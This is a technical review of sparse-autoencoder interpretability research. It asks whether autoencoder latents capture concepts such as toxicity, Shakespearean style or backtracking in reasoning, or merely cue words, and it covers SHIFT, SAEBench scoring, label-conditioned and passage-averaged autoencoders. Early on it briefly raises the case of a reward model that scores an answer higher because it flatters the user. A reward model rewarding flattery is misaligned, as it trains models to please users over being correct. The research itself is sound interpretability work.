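The researchers who did the re-analysis blame the dataset rather than SHIFT. They want SHIFT tested on distinctions that don't depend on vocabulary, such as whether a reward model, which scores answers during training, gives an answer a higher score because it is correct or because it flatters the user. One commenter was less sure that SHIFT would pass, because if it worked on the biographies only because it effectively deleted gendered words, it might fail wherever deletion fails. The Gemma result is weak evidence against this concern,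 because the autoencoders for that model didn't cover the embeddings.

The same commenter pointed out that SHIFT, unlike deletion, can expose a cue nobody has thought of. Pronouns are an obvious cue for gender, but few people would have listed the final period as a cue for recognizing ChatGPT's writing. Someone reading the most influential latents might notice one that fires on punctuation.

There is also some evidence that removing latents can be more selective than deleting words. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller switched off latents in Gemma-2-9B and reduced its stereotypes about which professions go with which race or gender. The model still recognized demographic groups from names as accurately as before. Deleting the names would have removed both the stereotypes and the recognition.

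### Deleting cue words from the labelled texts

Deletion can also test a latent selected for style or toxicity. The researcher removes the cue words from every text in both sets, runs the texts through the model again, and repeats the ranking. If texts with the word deleted behave like texts that never had it, latent A falls from 90 to 51 per cent, while latent B falls only from 89 to 85.

The deletion test depends on how complete the word list is. One biography in Bias in Bios calls its subject Alison and mentions that she is the mother of two, and deleting pronouns and titles removes neither clue. Such clues evidently did little harm there, given the 93.7 per cent accuracy, but they could matter more when the intended concept is harder to detect. A list of swear words will miss new slang and deliberate misspellings. For Shakespeare, removing "shall" leaves "thou" and "hath", so latents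 that detect those words would keep their scores.

A longer list creates the opposite problem, because some of the words, such as "idiot", are part of the concept. A toxicity latent that stops firing once the insult is gone is working correctly. Deleting every archaic word from a play would also make its lines less Shakespearean, so people would have to check whether the edited texts still express the concept, as they would with rewritten texts.

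Deleting a word can also make a sentence ungrammatical, as when removing "shall" leaves "Tell him he not speak with me". Most of these errors will be in Shakespeare's lines, where "shall" was common, so a latent for broken grammar could separate the two sets. Replacing the word instead of deleting it avoids this problem. For example, "shall" can become "will", and "he" and "she" can become "they" with the verbs adjusted.

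### The spurious-correlation score in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into a score for comparing autoencoders. If $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased probe's accuracy on the intended label, $A_{\text{abl}}$ its accuracy after some latents are set to zero, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ the accuracy of a probe trained on the intended label, then

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

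A score of 1 means that switching off the latents recovered all the lost accuracy, and 0 means that it recovered none.

To choose latents without a person, the researchers train a probe on the unwanted label, such as gender. With $w_i$ as the latent's decoder column and $P$ as the probe's weights, the latent's importance is

$$I_i = (w_i\cdot P)\,(\bar a_{\text{pos}} - \bar a_{\text{neg}})$$

The first factor measures how strongly the latent pushes the probe towards one answer. The second is the difference between the latent's mean values on the two classes, so a latent that is equally active on both has zero importance. The method switches off the latents with the highest importance.

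This is fast, but it requires someone to name and label the cue in advance, so it loses SHIFT's main advantage over deletion. The researchers also tried a version closer to the original, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged each latent from its top five contexts and the words it promotes. Claude's agreement with human labels was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.81.

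A high score doesn't show that the latents follow a concept. In the professor and nurse task on Pythia, accuracy rose from 59 to 90 per cent with a single top-k autoencoder. That is a score of 0.91 if the oracle's accuracy is the 93 per cent that Marks and colleagues reported. Removing only embedding latents raised accuracy to 86 per cent, a score of 0.79, even though those latents can detect only tokens.

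The score also depends on the probe. In Gemma-2-2B, the biased probe relied more on profession than on gender, so the researchers reversed the task and treated profession as the cue to remove. In the best result for professors and nurses, accuracy on gender rose from 64 to 83 per cent and accuracy on profession fell from 86 to 65. Training the probe with larger batches left it with so little gender information that there would have been almost none to recover.

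Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) use the score as one of eight measures in *SAEBench*. They remove between 5 and 500 latents and focus on the results for 20. Besides the biographies, they use Amazon reviews labeled by product category and sentiment. Sentiment is probably harder to remove by deleting a short list of words, so the reviews would make a better comparison between latents and word deletion. For most designs, larger autoencoders scored worse, even when the researchers controlled for the number of latents removed. They suspect that larger autoencoders split or absorb a concept's latent, which makes the concept harder to remove completely.

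These comparisons may not be reliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* tested the score on artificial data with known features. With ten latents removed, a perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of 35 trained ones. With 500 removed, the rank correlation between the score and one measure of true quality was −0.64, so better autoencoders tended to score worse. On a real language model, the score with ten latents removed fell during training for two of four autoencoders. The paper recommends against using the score, but it is still used, for example in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026).

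The underlying design could still help with toxicity. A researcher could train a probe on hostile texts with swearing and friendly texts without it, switch off the profanity latents, and test the probe on all four combinations of hostility and swearing. If the probe then classified hostility more accurately in polite threats and friendly swearing, the model's activations would contain information about hostility beyond the swear words. The test would not identify a single latent for hostility, and it would require texts labelled for both hostility and swearing.

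### Filtering latents by their labels

The easiest way to remove word latents is to have a language model filter them by their labels. Jiang and colleagues did this while looking for surprising pairs of latents that fire in the same documents. Their prompt told the model to keep labels about a specific concept, topic, object or style, and to reject those about generic formatting, grammar or common words. They gave the model no example texts or activations.

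The filter works well enough for their purpose of shortening a list that people would then inspect, but it can't identify lexical proxies whose labels name a concept. The latent that fires on "coff" in "coffin" has a label about coffee and would pass, as would a profanity latent labelled "hostile language". Kantamneni and colleagues had the same problem when they pruned latents by the relevance of their descriptions.

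It can also reject latents that a researcher needs. Much of Shakespeare's style lies in grammar and sentence structure, so a latent for inverted word order might be useful in a style detector, but its label would describe grammar. The prompt for a style search would have to allow such labels.

Jiang and colleagues also used a second filter, which does look at activations. They found that some pairs of latents with quite different labels fired mostly on the same token or on neighboring ones. Either the labels were poor and both latents represented one thing, or a rare token activated both. They could discard such pairs as trivial. The same check would help with a list of candidate toxicity latents, since several latents that all fire on one swear word are unlikely to be detecting separate aspects of hostility.

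They also tested labels against whole documents. A language model wrote a new label for each latent, then marked which of 1,000 documents had the property in the label. The researchers compared those marks with the documents where the latent fired. This can show that a latent labelled "hostile language" actually detects profanity, as long as the documents include threats without swearing and friendly messages with it.

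## Training methods meant to favour concepts over words

Testing can show that a latent detects a word rather than a concept, but the autoencoder may not contain a latent that detects the concept. Researchers have tried to produce one by training a latent directly on concept labels or by training the autoencoder on stretches of text longer than one token.

### Adding the label to the loss

Label training began in 2024 with SCAR (Sparse Conditioned Autoencoder), in which Härle and colleagues reserved one latent for the concept and added a conditioning loss to the usual reconstruction error. The total loss for one token is

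$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\|\hat{x}-x\|_2^2}{\|x\|_2^2} - \big[\,y\log s + (1-y)\log(1-s)\,\big], \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-h_0}}$$

Here $x$ is the output of the feed-forward part of block 25 in Llama3-8B, $h_0$ is the reserved latent's value before the sparsity rule is applied, and $y$ is the label. The formula for $s$ squeezes the latent's value into the range from 0 to 1, and the conditioning loss is smallest when $s$ matches the label.

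In RealToxicityPrompts and the Shakespeare pairs, labels apply to whole texts, so every token gets its text's label. In "Tell him he shall not speak with me", the tokens "him" and "me" get the same label as "shall". Härle and colleagues expect this to do little harm, because tokens unrelated to the concept occur under both labels and should average out.

In 2025 they revised the method as the Guided Sparse Autoencoder, the label-trained autoencoder in their experiment on removing the best latents. It takes the residual stream as input, reserves one latent for each of several concepts, and averages the conditioning loss over these concepts.

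### SCAR's results

The reserved latent's average value rose with the label on all four of SCAR's test sets, two on toxicity, one on safety and one on Shakespeare. For comparison, Härle and colleagues trained autoencoders without labels and used a decision tree to pick the best latent. On toxicity, that latent's average changed only slightly as the texts became more toxic.

On the Shakespeare data, the unconditioned latent had higher values on the modern lines than on the Shakespearean ones. It could still help a decision tree classify lines, because a threshold works equally well whichever set lies above it. But raising the latent's value to make a model write like Shakespeare would probably produce more modern English.

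SCAR also needed up to 98 per cent fewer tree nodes to reach an F1 score of 0.9. To steer the model, Härle and colleagues multiplied the reserved latent's value by a factor between −100 and 100 and fed the autoencoder's reconstruction back into the model. This cut toxicity by about 15 per cent on average and by up to 30 per cent on the most toxic prompts. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed. Steering with the unconditioned autoencoder produced nonsense.

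Two of their examples suggest different things about what the latent represents. One prompt calls the American government stupid, and the unsteered model repeats the insult. The steered model writes that the White House will have made a big mistake, and the toxicity score falls from 0.82 to 0.03. This keeps the criticism but drops the insulting word, as one would expect if the latent represented insulting words. The other prompt is an angry message full of swearing about a video, which the steered model continues by promising the reader a free T-shirt. That changes the tone as well as the vocabulary.

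### What the conditioning loss rewards

A short calculation shows why labels alone don't remove the confound between a concept and its cue words. Take all the tokens whose activations look alike to the latent, and suppose a share $q$ of them come from texts with the concept. Their average conditioning loss is

$$-\big[\,q\log s + (1-q)\log(1-s)\,\big]$$

Its derivative is zero at $s = q$, so the best value for the latent is the share of similar tokens that came from texts with the concept.

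Suppose the latent could see only the current word. "Shall" is about 20 times as common in *Macbeth* as in modern British English. With equal amounts of each text, about 95 per cent of the occurrences of the word would be Shakespearean, so the loss would push the latent to 0.95 at "shall". A word equally common in both sets would get 0.5. The averaging that Härle and colleagues expect works for neutral words, but it leaves cue words such as "shall" with strong values.

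Real activations also hold context, and using it lowers the loss. But the loss doesn't penalize the latent for relying on "shall", which predicts the label very well. Before the sparsity rule is applied, the reserved latent's value is a weighted sum of the activation's components, so conditioning amounts to training a logistic regression inside the autoencoder, except that the reconstruction error also affects the weights. Kantamneni and colleagues found that an ordinary logistic regression learned to recognize ChatGPT's writing by its punctuation, and a conditioned latent trained on the same texts could easily do the same.

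SCAR's latent may be responding to profanity even though it transfers to ToxicChat, since Perspective scored both datasets. ToxicChat's own yes-or-no labels would probably have been a more independent check, but a profanity latent could still do well on them if the toxic messages contained more swearing than the others.

Labels give the researcher a way to correct the problem. Adding statutes labelled 0 until "shall" was equally common under both labels would lower its best word-only value from 0.95 to 0.5. The statutes would have to be varied, or mixed with other modern text containing "shall". Otherwise the latent might learn to treat words like "tenant" as signs of non-Shakespearean text and still fire on "shall" elsewhere. For toxicity, the researcher would add threats without swearing and friendly messages with it, all labelled by people. Härle and colleagues didn't add such texts in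 either paper.

### Steering with the guided autoencoder

The guided autoencoder steers by adding a multiple of the reserved latent's decoder column to the residual stream. Härle and colleagues scaled the column relative to the length of each token's activation. They subtracted it at 40 per cent of that length to reduce toxicity and added it at 20 per cent to make text more Shakespearean. The table compares four of the seven methods they tested. The simple steering vector also comes from labelled examples but needs no autoencoder.

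| Method | Toxicity | Shakespeare | Both together | Private information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Simple steering vector | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Guided autoencoder | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

The guided autoencoder scored highest or tied for highest in every column. The gain on toxicity was small, partly because the unsteered model already scored 0.89. A language model judge also rated the guided autoencoder's continuations higher in direct comparisons.

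Each score averages a measure of the concept with a language model's rating of the writing. For toxicity, the concept measure is one minus the Perspective score, so the training labels and the evaluation share any bias against swear words. For Shakespeare, the measure comes from a classifier that was trained on the same paired lines and is 88 per cent accurate. This classifier may well score text higher for containing "thou" and "shall". The scores therefore show that steering works by the standard of the labels, but the labels may track particular words rather than the concept.

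Härle and colleagues attribute the improvement to adjusting the steering according to how strongly the concept is present. But they fixed this adjustment at 1 when steering a single concept, so it can't explain the gains when only toxicity or only Shakespeare was steered. Those gains seem more likely to come from a better direction learned by training with labels.

Steering also reduced toxicity in other models, by 86 to 93 per cent across two versions of Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and Gemma2-9B. Grammar and spelling declined by about 1 per cent in the smaller models and by 12 per cent in the largest.

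### Adding labels to an existing autoencoder

A researcher can also make a guided autoencoder by finetuning an existing one. Härle and colleagues finetuned the public autoencoder they had used for comparison, using the conditioning loss on a few million tokens, a tiny fraction of its original training data. The finetuned rows below are for 100 passes over the data at the higher of two learning rates. A reconstruction score of 1 means that the language model predicts text as well as before.

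| Autoencoder | Best latent, Shakespeare | Best latent, toxicity | Reconstruction, Shakespeare / toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided from scratch | 89% | 78% | 0.69 / 0.81 |
| Public, no labels | 81% | 79% | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Public, finetuned with labels | 86% | 83% | 0.98 / 0.98 |

Finetuning looks like the better choice. Compared with training from scratch, it was three points less accurate on Shakespeare but five points more accurate on toxicity, and it preserved nearly all of the public autoencoder's ability to reconstruct activations. Reconstruction suffered more for private information, falling from 0.99 to 0.90, while accuracy rose from 64 to 76 per cent.

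In the paper's main comparison of finetuning with "pretraining", Härle and colleagues describe the pretraining rows as guided training from the start, but the numbers come from the public autoencoder before it was trained on any labels.

The published scores also imply that finetuning left the other detectors in place. The public autoencoder's second-best latent scores about 79 per cent on Shakespeare before finetuning and 78 or 79 per cent after. For toxicity, the figures are about 68 and 67 per cent. Any word detectors among these latents are presumably still there, so contrastive selection could still find them.

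The main drawback of this approach is that it needs labelled data. Härle and colleagues note that such data may be scarce and that supervising many concepts quickly becomes impractical. Someone also has to know in advance which concepts matter, whereas an ordinary autoencoder can find concepts that nobody thought to label.

### Keeping latents steady from token to token

Methods that use longer stretches of text don't need concept labels. They rely on the fact that a topic or a tone usually lasts for many tokens, while a particular word occupies one or two. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, built this into the loss. They set aside a fifth of the latents as "high-level" and trained that group to reconstruct each activation as well as it could alone. The full set of latents also had to reconstruct the same activation, so the other four fifths learned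 to supply what the high-level group left out. They then added a contrastive loss on the high-level group:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\big(s(z_t^{(i)},\,z_{t-1}^{(i)})\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(s(z_t^{(i)},\,z_{t-1}^{(j)})\big)}$$

Here $z_t^{(i)}$ holds the high-level latents at a token from text $i$, $z_{t-1}^{(i)}$ those at the token before, and $s$ is their cosine similarity. A matching term compares the tokens in the opposite direction. The loss is low when the high-level latents have similar values at neighboring tokens and different values at tokens from different texts. A latent that fires at "shall" but not at the next token makes the neighbors less similar, so the loss discourages such latents in the high-level group. The other four fifths of the latents can still detect words.

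Bhalla and colleagues tested this method on exam questions with Gemma 2 2B and a small Pythia model. Classifiers using a few latents from their autoencoder identified a question's subject better than classifiers using latents from two comparison autoencoders, and identified parts of speech about as well. In Pythia, accuracy on the subject fell by seven points when they replaced the contrastive loss with a simple penalty on changes between neighboring tokens. The method made reconstruction only slightly worse, but training needs more memory because each token must be paired with the one before it.

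Steering gave similar evidence. A high-level latent for medical case reports kept the model writing coherent medical text even at high strength, while a similar latent from a comparison autoencoder made it repeat digits.

However, word latents and accidental cues remained. Bhalla and colleagues compared replies that people had chosen or rejected in a dataset about harmful requests. The 15 latents that differed most included "crime and malicious activities" but also "transition words and phrases" and "the word the". Rejected replies averaged 49 tokens and chosen ones 38, and the researchers traced several of the less relevant latents to this difference in length. They rightly count this as a useful discovery about the data, but contrastive selection on this autoencoder evidently still picks up any difference between the two sets, whether or not it belongs to the concept.

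A steady latent can also depend on a single word. For example, a latent that switched on at a swear word and stayed on until the end of the message would satisfy the contrastive loss but miss a threat that contains no swearing.

### Averaging a passage before encoding it

Another approach trains the autoencoder on the average activation of a passage. Suppose a word adds a component of size 1 at one token, while a concept adds a component of 0.3 at every token. In an autoencoder trained on single tokens, the word's component is the larger of the two at that token. Averaged over a 128-token passage, the word's component shrinks to 1/128, or about 0.008, while the concept's remains 0.3.

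Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, did this for chatbot conversations, averaging over one message at a time. In one example, the chatbot wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The averaged autoencoder had active latents for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while an ordinary one had latents only for digits and arithmetic. The researchers chose this example for its contrast. They also had a language model compare descriptions of the averaged latents with descriptions of the ordinary latents that had the highest maximum values. In 80 per cent of 2,000 blind comparisons, it judged that the averaged latents' descriptions covered a message's characteristics more completely.

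The same averaging discards detail that other tasks need. Specific words are poor evidence of a text's style or tone, but they are very useful for identifying the text. Given only the latents' descriptions, the judge picked the right message out of ten 74 per cent of the time with averaged latents and 95 per cent of the time with ordinary ones.

The averaged autoencoder also can't be used on single tokens. Its reconstruction error there was 1.80, compared with 0.16 for the ordinary autoencoder, on a scale where always guessing zero gives 1. Der and colleagues built a nested version that trains half its latents on averages and all of them on tokens. It reconstructed both well but did worse than either separate autoencoder when the judge compared how completely the latents described a message.

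*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies an autoencoder to whole steps of a model's written reasoning, which are longer than a token but shorter than a message. It uses steps because the direction of an argument is hard to see in single tokens.

### Predicting a neighboring passage

Averaging changes what the autoencoder reads, but the target is still the passage's own average, which contains traces of its words. Wang and colleagues tested whether a different target would help. They took neighboring chunks A and B from the same document, each 32 to 512 tokens long, and ran the language model on each separately, so that A's activations held no information about B. With $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ as the two average activations, the three versions have these targets:

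| Version | Input | What the latents must predict |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-Chunk | $\mu_A$ | $\mu_A$ |
| Cross-Chunk | $\mu_A$ | $\mu_B$ (and $\mu_A$ from $\mu_B$) |
| Joint-Chunk | $\mu_A$ | $\mu_A$ with all latents, and $\mu_B$ with half of them |

Mean-Chunk and Cross-Chunk minimize the squared errors

$$\|\hat{y}(\mu_A)-\mu_A\|_2^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\|\hat{y}(\mu_A)-\mu_B\|_2^2+\|\hat{y}(\mu_B)-\mu_A\|_2^2\Big)$$

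where $\hat{y}$ is the decoder's prediction. Both also include a small term that revives latents which have stopped firing. In the main version of Joint-Chunk, A's own average has a weight of 0.8 and the neighbor's has 0.2.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Mean-Chunk preserves surface details along with meaning. Cross-Chunk should preserve fewer, because a phrase that occurs only in passage A does not help predict passage B. If both passages describe an eruption in different words, A helps predict B through their shared subject.

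But some cue words recur throughout a document. If a passage of Shakespeare uses "thou" several times, the next passage is likely to use it too, so Cross-Chunk training favours learning a latent for such words. Averaging doesn't eliminate them either. "Shall", "thou", "thee", "thy" and "hath" make up about 1.9 per cent of *Macbeth*, so a direction common to all five would keep about 2 per cent of its size in the average, however long the passage. The same would be true of swear words on a forum where everyone swears.

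### More latents with a shared meaning

All the autoencoders in this comparison were trained on activations from layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using the same billion tokens. In the census of 1,000 random latents, 34.8 per cent of Mean-Chunk's latents had a stable meaning that no surface rule could explain, compared with 17.2 per cent of an ordinary autoencoder's and 16.8 per cent of the Temporal autoencoder's. Keeping latents steady from token to token, as the Temporal autoencoder does, therefore didn't make meaningful ones more common by this measure.

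The census may understate how well the ordinary and Temporal autoencoders did. The language model that judged each latent received whole passages of 128 tokens without the activation values, so a latent that fires on a meaningful detail at one token would be hard to recognize. Even so, a doubling is a large difference, and almost two thirds of Mean-Chunk's latents still failed.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether latents could connect two passages from the same document that share few words. For each query passage, they ranked 749 candidates by how similar their latent values were to the query's, and counted a success if the query's partner was in the top five. The query and its partner could have at most 10 per cent of their combined vocabulary in common, so two passages with 60 distinct words each could share up to ten. Cross-Chunk succeeded on 77.0 per cent of queries, and Temporal,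 the best of the token-level autoencoders, on 64.1 per cent. Random ranking would succeed on less than 1 per cent.

This is good evidence that Cross-Chunk's latents together capture more than vocabulary, although the test closely resembles its training task. It doesn't show that any single latent follows a concept, because the ranking uses all the latents at once and many topic words can together produce a good match.

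The gains also vary by subject. In a separate test on scientific papers, 70.6 per cent of a paper's nearest neighbours in Cross-Chunk's latent values came from the same field, compared with 66.7 per cent for the ordinary autoencoder and 66.6 per cent for Mean-Chunk. The token-level autoencoders did better on economics and mathematics.

### Backtracking without its cue words

The most relevant experiment, by Wang and colleagues, tests single latents on cue-free and cue-only text. A language model wrote 500 passages for each of five kinds of reasoning: explaining a cause, planning, backtracking, following an assumption, and generalizing from examples. For each kind, the researchers used 400 passages to choose one latent from each autoencoder and kept the other 100 for testing. They set each latent's threshold so that it fired on at most 5 per cent of ordinary documents.

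A language model then rewrote each test passage in two ways. The cue-free version kept the reasoning but removed the typical words, and the cue-only version kept some of those words but removed the reasoning. Reviewers who couldn't see the latents' scores rejected failed rewrites.

Mean-Chunk's backtracking latent fired on 66 per cent of the cue-free passages, while the backtracking latents in the ordinary and Temporal autoencoders fired on under 5 per cent. With 100 passages, the standard error on the 66 per cent is about five percentage points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

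Backtracking is the result that Wang and colleagues highlight, and the averages over all five kinds of reasoning are more modest. Their overall score is the mean of recall on cue-free text, $R$, and the share of cue-only text on which the latent stays silent. If $F$ is the false-alarm rate on cue-only text, the score is

$$G = \frac{R + (1-F)}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R - F = 2G - 1$$

A latent that never fires scores 50 per cent, as does one that always fires. This makes the published averages easier to interpret:

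| Autoencoder | Average score | Cue-free recall minus cue-only false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.6% | −7 points |
| Temporal | 25.9% | −48 points |
| Joint-Chunk, three other weightings | 59.2–64.0% | +18 to +28 points |

The Temporal latents behaved like lexical proxies. They fired far more often on text with the words but no reasoning than on text with the reasoning but no typical words. They also had the highest recall on the original passages, where words and reasoning occur together, so they would have ranked first on an ordinary test set. Joint-Chunk's latents were better than chance but far from the 100-point difference of a perfect concept latent.

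The test is harder on the token-level autoencoders than on the chunk-level ones. Wang and colleagues chose the cue words partly from tokens that activated the ordinary and Temporal latents. They removed these words from the cue-free passages and put them into the cue-only ones, but didn't do the same for words that might activate the chunk-level latents. For example, a Mean-Chunk latent for backtracking could depend on words about obstacles and changes of route, which might survive the rewriting. The researchers defend their design because they want to find reasoning that lacks the usual cues. That goal is sensible, but a fair comparison would also target each latent's own cue words, as Ma and colleagues did when they inserted top tokens.

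Some of the ordinary autoencoder's false alarms also came from the scoring rule, which used the highest value at any token in a document, so one occurrence of a cue word was enough to trigger a false alarm. When Wang and colleagues averaged the autoencoder's latent values over 128-token chunks and reset the threshold, its backtracking latent rejected 24 points more of the cue-only passages but recognized 31 points fewer of the original ones. The same change moved the Temporal results by no more than five points.

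### Toxicity and style remain untested

None of these papers tests a latent on toxic text without swear words or insults, or on Shakespearean text without archaic words. Härle and colleagues studied toxicity and Shakespearean style but did not separate either concept from its cue words, and Wang and colleagues made that separation only for reasoning.

Averaging may help less with the datasets that Härle and colleagues used. The original lines and the toxicity prompts are about 12 words or tokens long on average, while the shortest chunk in training had 32 tokens. A single "shall" in a 12-token line keeps a twelfth of its size in the average, about ten times as much as in a 128-token passage. Whole scenes and comment threads would suit these autoencoders better.

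In toxicity detection, averaging over a long passage would suppress a short threat as well as a swear word. A ten-token threat in a friendly 500-token message makes up only 2 per cent of the average. Shorter chunks would reduce this problem. A chunk-level latent also has one value for the whole passage, so a moderator who received an alarm would have to read the passage to find the threat.

Training a conditioned latent on a passage's average activation would combine the two approaches. Each text would then have one label and one set of latent values, so neutral tokens would not need their own labels. But a latent trained on the Shakespeare pairs could still rely on "thou", which would predict the label unless the comparison texts also used it.
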